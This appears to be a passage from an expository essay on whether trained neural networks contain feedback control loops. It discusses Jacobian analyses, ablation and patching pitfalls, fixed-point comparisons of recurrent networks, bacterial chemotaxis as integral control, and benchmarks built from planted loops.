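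The map of basins therefore helps to predict how far to push, though it improves only modestly on a well-tuned fixed strength. This success is weaker evidence that layers pull activations into a basin, because the lowest point could be where typical Chinese activations lie, and aiming for it would then work without any pull. To test for a pull, an experimenter could aim slightly to one side of the lowest point and check whether the next layers bring the activation closer to it.

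### Recovery from corrupted input

Corrupting the input text is a more natural disturbance than rotating a vector. In the study of corrupted number sequences mentioned earlier, Garg and Beck compared the internal states of a ten-layer transformer on clean and corrupted versions of the same sequence. When the model still gave the right answer, the two states at the last position had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 across the layers. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer.

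The successful runs thus stayed close to their normal course rather than leaving it and returning. If they had returned, similarity would have been low in early layers and risen in later ones. They may have stayed close because every layer corrected the disturbance, or because the disturbance barely reached the last position.

Garg and Beck replaced activations in the corrupted run with those from the clean run to see where the damage mattered. At the first layer, replacing an activation at a corrupted position affected the answer about 20 times as much as replacing one elsewhere. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacements at uncorrupted positions had more effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect came from the last position. The model may therefore recover by drawing on intact parts of the text, without repairing the damaged ones.

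The head ablations mentioned earlier, which hardly changed the average accuracy, made all eight heads in one layer attend equally to every available position. These are the figures at three levels of corruption:

| Numbers corrupted | Accuracy without ablation | Accuracy with one layer's heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.225 |

No single layer seems to be responsible for the recovery, though an average over ten layers could hide the effect of one important layer. The ablated heads also kept passing on an average of the earlier positions. This model has no MLP layers, so its recovery cannot depend on the components that produce plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

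Garg and Beck also tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A linear probe could tell corrupted prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, and on science questions it could still do so in the final layers. With scores that high, the probe must have detected the corruption in many prompts that the models answered correctly, so a trace of the disturbance could persist even when the answer was right.

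### Does a small push shrink from layer to layer?

Layerwise Jacobians come closest to measuring the displacement itself. A transformer layer's Jacobian is the sum of the identity matrix, which passes a displacement on unchanged, and the layer's own response to it. If an eigenvalue of the Jacobian has an absolute value below 1, the response partly opposes displacements along the corresponding eigenvector.

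Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated the Jacobians of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17 to 30 per cent of the eigenvalues exceeded 1 in absolute value, so most patterns of displacement shrank. In an untrained version of OLMo, the eigenvalues clustered near 1. Training therefore seems to have made the layers counteract small displacements, an effect that neither saturation nor dilution would produce.

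However, these eigenvalues come from an average Jacobian for each layer. If a layer rotated a displacement by 60 degrees one way on half of the texts and 60 degrees the other way on the rest, the average would halve the displacement's length, although the layer itself never changed it. This is a concern because about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues were complex, which indicates rotation. The researchers also ran each layer on one token at a time, so the results leave out attention to the rest of the text.

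They then multiplied the Jacobians together to follow a displacement from the first layer to the last, and measured the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of directions that dominate the result. The effective rank was 6.7 for Llama, out of 4,096 dimensions, and 5.9 for Gemma. For OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 after.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude from a low effective rank that only about seven directions survive passage through Llama, but the layers could instead be amplifying a few directions greatly and leaving the others unchanged. Effective rank depends only on the directions' relative sizes. If one direction grows tenfold and another keeps its original length, the effective rank of the pair is only 1.06, even though the second hasn't shrunk.

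Measuring the length of one small displacement after every layer, on one text, would separate these cases. The displacement has to stay inside the plateau, and the rest of the text has to remain in place. If the displacement shrinks below its initial length, freezing the later MLP outputs at their undisturbed values, as in the test proposed for self-repair, would show whether those layers shorten it. Whether such a correction counts as feedback would still depend on what the layers respond to.

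## Why are trained networks hard to read as control systems?

In a designed controller, it is easy to tell what a correction responds to because each job has its own part. A sensor measures the controlled variable, a comparator subtracts the measurement from a stored setpoint, and an actuator turns the difference into a correction. Training rewards a network only for its results, so a network can regulate something well without a distinct sensor, comparator, or actuator.

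### A setpoint folded into a bias

Suppose a thermostat has a setpoint of 20 degrees and a gain of 0.5. If *y* is the room temperature and *u* is the heating (or cooling, when negative), its rule is

*u* = 0.5(20 − *y*).

A unit in a network multiplies its input by a weight and adds a constant, called a bias. Multiplying out the brackets gives a unit that does the same job:

*u* = −0.5*y* + 10.

This unit has no comparator, and the number 20 appears nowhere in it. The setpoint is now the bias divided by the size of the weight. Doubling the weight to −1 to strengthen the control, without changing the bias, lowers the setpoint to 10 degrees. An earlier layer can make the setpoint even harder to recognize. If the unit receives *m* = 2*y* + 3 instead of *y*, the rule *u* = −0.25*m* + 10.75 produces the same heating. An experimenter could still find the setpoint by varying the temperature until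 the heating changed sign.

Controllers with a memory can merge more of their parts. Li, Sarma and colleagues (2023), in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception–action loop enables fast and accurate behavior*, describe a standard design for following a moving object with a hand. It keeps an estimate *x̂* of the distance between the two, and updates it from the sensor reading *y* and its own action *u*:

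*x̂*′ = *Ax̂* + *Bu* + *L*(*y* − *Cx̂*), with *u* = *Kx̂*.

*A* predicts how the distance changes by itself, *B* predicts the effect of the action, *C* predicts the sensor reading, and *L* sets how strongly the estimate responds to a wrong prediction. With *A*, *B* and *C* equal to 1, *K* = −0.5 and *L* = 0.25, the whole update reduces to

*x̂*′ = 0.25*x̂* + 0.25*y*.

The weight on *x̂* is 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which combines three separate predictions. Someone who found this weight in a trained network would probably think the unit just loses three-quarters of its value at each step. Li and colleagues point out that engineers can remove internal pathways this way if they duplicate *K* or *L* elsewhere. Even a designed controller therefore has several equivalent wiring diagrams, and nothing in training favors the readable one.

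### Different weights, similar fixed points

Two networks with the same behaviour can also have different weights. Some of the differences are trivial. In a plain tanh network, a researcher can renumber the units, or reverse the signs of a unit's bias and its connections to other parts of the network, without changing any output. For ten units, these changes give about 3.7 billion versions of one network.

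*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) looked for deeper differences by training 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: remembering three signs, producing sine waves, and adding up whichever of two signals a cue indicates. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 random seeds.

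The researchers first compared the networks' patterns of activity. Their main method keeps the directions that account for about 95 per cent of the variation, then measures how well a linear transformation aligns two networks. This method grouped networks by architecture and activation function. On the cue task, it could rate a trained network as more similar to an untrained one than to a trained one with a different activation function.

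They then compared fixed points. For the memory task, they started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points, recorded where it went, and drew the results as a graph. These graphs were very similar across architectures, so a map of fixed points may be a better way to compare loops than weights or activity patterns.

The agreement has limits. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were under 10 per cent of the total but the most likely to differ from the rest. On the cue task, the plain networks added up the signal with a single pattern whose eigenvalue was about 1, while the gated networks used many patterns. Disabling one slow pattern should therefore do much more damage in a plain network than in a gated one, even though both have a line attractor.

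It is also unclear how far the task itself requires these fixed points. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a handful of solution types for each task it studied, and traced the type a two-neuron network reached back to its initial weights. Some differences between solutions appeared only when the networks had to extrapolate. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* observes that a loose target allows varied solutions. For example, a network that must produce a rhythm anywhere between 30 and 50 Hz can peak at many frequencies.

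*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a deliberate search for such variety. All 40 of its standard networks developed the usual two line attractors on the cue task, regardless of random seed or initial weight scale. The researchers then trained new networks with a penalty that was larger when their activity better predicted a standard network's activity. On the three-sign memory task, the first of these networks had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories. The second had a fixed point for each memory, but none was stable.

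These alternative networks produced slightly imperfect outputs, and standard networks usually did better under training conditions. The alternatives sometimes did better in heavy noise. Standard networks therefore agree partly because ordinary training tends to find simple solutions.

### Quiet units with a large effect

Researchers often simplify a network by keeping only the directions in which its activity varies most. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows how this can discard the important part. In the paper's task, a linear network receives a pulse and has to output the pulse's size after a delay.

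The best way to hold a value while keeping the weights small is a single pattern of activity that feeds back into itself. If the aim is to keep activity low, a chain of units works better. Each unit amplifies the value and passes it on, so the value becomes large only when the answer is due.

In a chain of three units where each passes on four times its value, a pulse of 1 appears as 1 in the first unit, 4 in the second and 16 in the third, which provides the output. The first unit accounts for only 0.4 per cent of the variation, measured by squared activity, so an analysis that kept 95 per cent of the variation would drop it. But adding 0.1 to the first unit when the pulse arrives changes the output by 1.6, while adding 0.1 to the third when the output is due changes it by 0.1.

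Networks that Qian and Pehlevan optimised for low activity had the same mismatch. Their wiring resembled an amplifying chain with added feedback connections. They were also very sensitive to noise, and penalising that sensitivity made them more active during the delay. Ordinary training favours the persistent pattern, so the mismatch may be weaker in most trained networks. Even where it is weak, variation is a poor guide to control loops, as the nearly motionless cursor in Powers's experiments showed.

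### Causes that single interventions miss

Ablation and patching measure effects directly, but they can still miss causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one changes nothing, and testing one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, the second cause acts only if the first is missing, as some backup heads seem to do.

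Control loops can share a job in a milder way. Suppose two proportional controllers, each with a gain of 2, act on the same variable without delay. Together they reduce the departure caused by a push of 1 to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Cutting one controller raises the departure to 0.33, and cutting both raises it to 1. Each single cut adds only 0.13, although the controllers together remove 0.8. A researcher who added up the effects of the single cuts would find about a third of the control.

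Testing combinations of components solves this, but the number of tests grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller suggests building up sets greedily, one component at a time, and also activating components that are normally inactive to see whether they can produce the behaviour. He acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. In these models, several causes of one effect usually add up, and each remains detectable.

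His other main problem is closer to regulation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The last event in a causal chain therefore does not always depend on the first.

In a perfect regulator with integral control, too, a push determines the correction and the correction affects the temperature, but the push has no lasting effect on the temperature. A run with a push of 1 therefore ends at the same temperature as a run without one. The usual patching score divides by the difference in behaviour between the two runs. That difference is zero here, so the score is undefined even though the loop is working perfectly.

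One way round this is to measure an internal quantity, such as the correction, instead of the final behaviour. Mueller did something similar in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained an internal feature that seemed to have no inputs. When he made that feature's activity the target of the search, he found a chain of features leading to it, from particular numbers to sequences of numbers and then to increasing sequences. But this approach produces a larger graph, because many components affect an internal quantity without having much effect on the output.

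### Ablations that create impossible states

An ablation can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. The simplest example is the thermostat unit, *u* = −0.5*y* + 10. Setting its measurement *y* to zero makes it heat the room as if the room were at 0 degrees, with *u* = 10, instead of switching the control off. Setting *y* to 20 would give no heating, which is closer to what "removing" the sensor should mean. In the dose experiments on language models, setting a value to zero was likewise a large push in a particular direction.

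Setting neurons to their average activity can be just as unnatural. Mueller repeats an example in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, and their average is the centre, a state that never occurs in the network. The sine-wave networks that Sussillo and Barak analysed had an unstable fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, so a network reset to its average state would hardly move at first. If a departure of 0.01 from that point grew by 5 per cent per step, it would take about 94 steps to reach 1. An experimenter who stopped recording earlier might wrongly conclude that the ablation had destroyed the source of the rhythm.

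Using values from real inputs helps, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic state. If two neurons have the values (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on another, replacing only the first neuron's value gives (0, 0), which is the centre of the circle again. The researcher would have to replace both values at once, and so would need to know beforehand that they belong together.

### A radio and a microprocessor

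One way to judge methods like these is to try them on a machine whose design is known. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells his argument. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while Lazebnik's biologist takes a hundred radios, removes one transistor from each and listens. If the radios then buzz, the biologist learns that the transistor is necessary for normal sound, but not what it does or how to repair the radio.

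Lazebnik's radio was a thought experiment, but Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a simulation of the chip found in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. They had the complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could record the voltage on every wire while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

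An earlier analysis of part of the wiring grouped the transistors into types. Some groups made sense. One contained transistors that store the chip's state, two consisted mainly of inverters, and another controlled how three storage registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups gave little idea of how it computes.

The lesions were more misleading. Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These are parts of general-purpose circuits, such as adders, which the games use differently, but a naive reader might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

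The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, and changes its internal state or the memory. This cycle is a feedback loop because the state left by one instruction affects the next, but the list of essential transistors doesn't show this loop.

The test put lesioning at a disadvantage because the only outcome recorded was whether a game started. Patching experiments on neural networks use finer measures and replace signals instead of destroying parts. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have told them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one calculation, instead of running a whole game. In other ways, the chip should have been an easy case, because engineers had designed it in separate modules.

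### A control loop found in bacteria

Biologists have identified a control loop in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, even though evolution, like training, doesn't work from a diagram. The bacterium swims towards favourable chemicals by changing its swimming pattern. Its response to a chemical returns to the original level even if the chemical stays, so it can detect further changes. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained this return as integral control.

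In a simplified version of the model, one enzyme adds chemical tags to the cell's receptors at a steady rate *R*. Another removes tags, but only from active receptors, at a rate of *B* times the receptors' activity *a*. The number of tags, *m*, therefore changes as

*m*′ = *m* + *R* − *Ba*.

Tags make the receptors more active. If a chemical outside the cell lowers their activity, tag removal slows, tags accumulate and the activity recovers. The system settles only when *a* = *R*/*B*, whatever the level of the outside chemical. With *R* = 1 and *B* = 4, the setpoint is 0.25. No molecule stores that number, just as no weight stores the number 20 in the thermostat unit.

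Other molecules can integrate an error in much the same way. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* describes a common arrangement in which the output drives a molecule's production while the molecule breaks down at a constant rate. The amount of the molecule stops changing only when the output makes the production rate equal to the breakdown rate.

A return to the original level does not prove feedback. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* notes that cells can also adapt through an incoherent feedforward loop, which has no return path despite its name. In this arrangement, a signal raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. Stronger evidence for feedback came from earlier work, cited by Yi and colleagues, showing that the adaptation stays precise despite dramatic changes in protein levels and reaction rates.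 A feedforward mechanism that relied on two routes of matching strength would have lost its precision under those changes. In the equation above, doubling *R* moves the setpoint to 0.5, but the activity still returns to it exactly.

*E. coli* is also a favourable case because its pathway is simple and its output is well defined. *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) reports that most bacteria have several versions of the proteins involved, which makes their pathways more complex.

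### Backward connections in the cortex

The brain is harder to read as a control system because many connections run backwards from motor areas to sensory areas, and a simple loop from sensing to action doesn't explain them. Li and colleagues argue that these connections compensate for delay. A controller with a slow sensor keeps receiving measurements of an error after it has started correcting it, so it risks correcting the same error twice. An internal signal can prevent this by subtracting the correction already under way from the delayed measurement.

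Their equations show the effect. Suppose an error persists until something corrects it, the sensor is one step late, and a single push creates an error of 1. The error then develops as follows:

| Controller | Error at successive steps |
|---|---|
| Best controller with internal feedback | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Same controller with the internal feedback cut | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 |
| Best controller without internal feedback | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19 |

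The swings in the second row never die out. On a harder task, where an uncorrected error at least doubles at each step, no controller of this simple type can stabilise the system without the internal signal.

Li and colleagues also considered two limbs whose separate controllers can communicate only after a delay. Because moving one limb disturbs the other, each controller has to send the other a prediction. This could explain why signals about the whole body appear in the brain's hand area. Even an optimal controller can therefore mix signals in one part of a network, so such a mixture is not necessarily a sign of disorder.

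This study is weaker evidence than the work on bacteria. It proves that internal feedback is necessary for the best performance in a class of idealised linear models, and its results match known features of the brain. But it didn't include an experiment that cut a backward connection in an animal and checked for the predicted swings. That experiment would be straightforward in a trained network with a delayed sensor.

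### The advantages of an artificial network

A trained network is easier to experiment on than a cell or a brain. Researchers can read every weight and set any internal value, which Mueller notes makes causal experiments far easier than in fields such as medicine. They can also repeat a run with the same inputs and random numbers and get the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

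Exact repetition greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose a push changes a variable by a tenth of its usual spread from trial to trial. In an animal, an experimenter would need about 770 trials with the push and 770 without it just to shrink the margin of error to the size of the effect. In a network, one run with the push and one without it give the exact effect in that situation, although other situations need their own runs.

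The microprocessor study shows that access alone isn't enough, because Jonas and Kording had all these advantages too. Researchers studying bacteria succeeded with much poorer access because they asked a narrower question. They chose one variable and predicted that it would return to a fixed level even if the parts changed greatly. A researcher who suspects a control loop in a network can make the same kind of prediction and test it with far less effort. Finding the right variable when nobody has proposed one is much harder.

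### Planted loops as a test of the methods

Researchers can test a search method by running it on a network into which they have built the structure it is meant to find. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on complex systems with a known design. Mueller calls for small models with overdetermination, preemption and broken causal chains built in, but does not mention feedback loops.

It is unclear whether any existing benchmark contains a planted control loop. A circuit planted in a single pass of an ordinary transformer can't be a control loop, because no signal returns to its source within that pass. Qian and Pehlevan's handcrafted recurrent networks come closer, because their wiring is known and some of them circulate signals as oscillations. But they store a value instead of regulating one, and they were built to compare how efficient different solutions are.

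A useful test network would contain an integral controller whose setpoint is encoded in its biases and whose signals are spread over many units. It would also need decoys: a feedforward compensator, a unit whose state passively decays, a saturated unit, and a positive feedback loop that only stores a value. Some versions should have two controllers for the same variable, to test whether a method detects the second. The method would have to identify the controlled variable, its setpoint and the return path.

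The decoys matter because real control loops may be rare. Suppose a method detects 90 per cent of planted loops and mistakes 5 per cent of decoys for loops. If a researcher applies it to 1,000 candidate variables, of which 10 are really controlled, it will report about 9 real loops and 50 false ones. Without planted examples, the researcher would have no estimate of either rate and could not tell that most of the reported loops were false.

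A high score would still not transfer fully to trained networks, because a planted loop may be tidier than one produced by training. Training the network further on another task would make the test more realistic, because the planted loop might then share units with other functions, as a learned loop probably would. Researchers would need to check during this training that the loop still regulates its variable.
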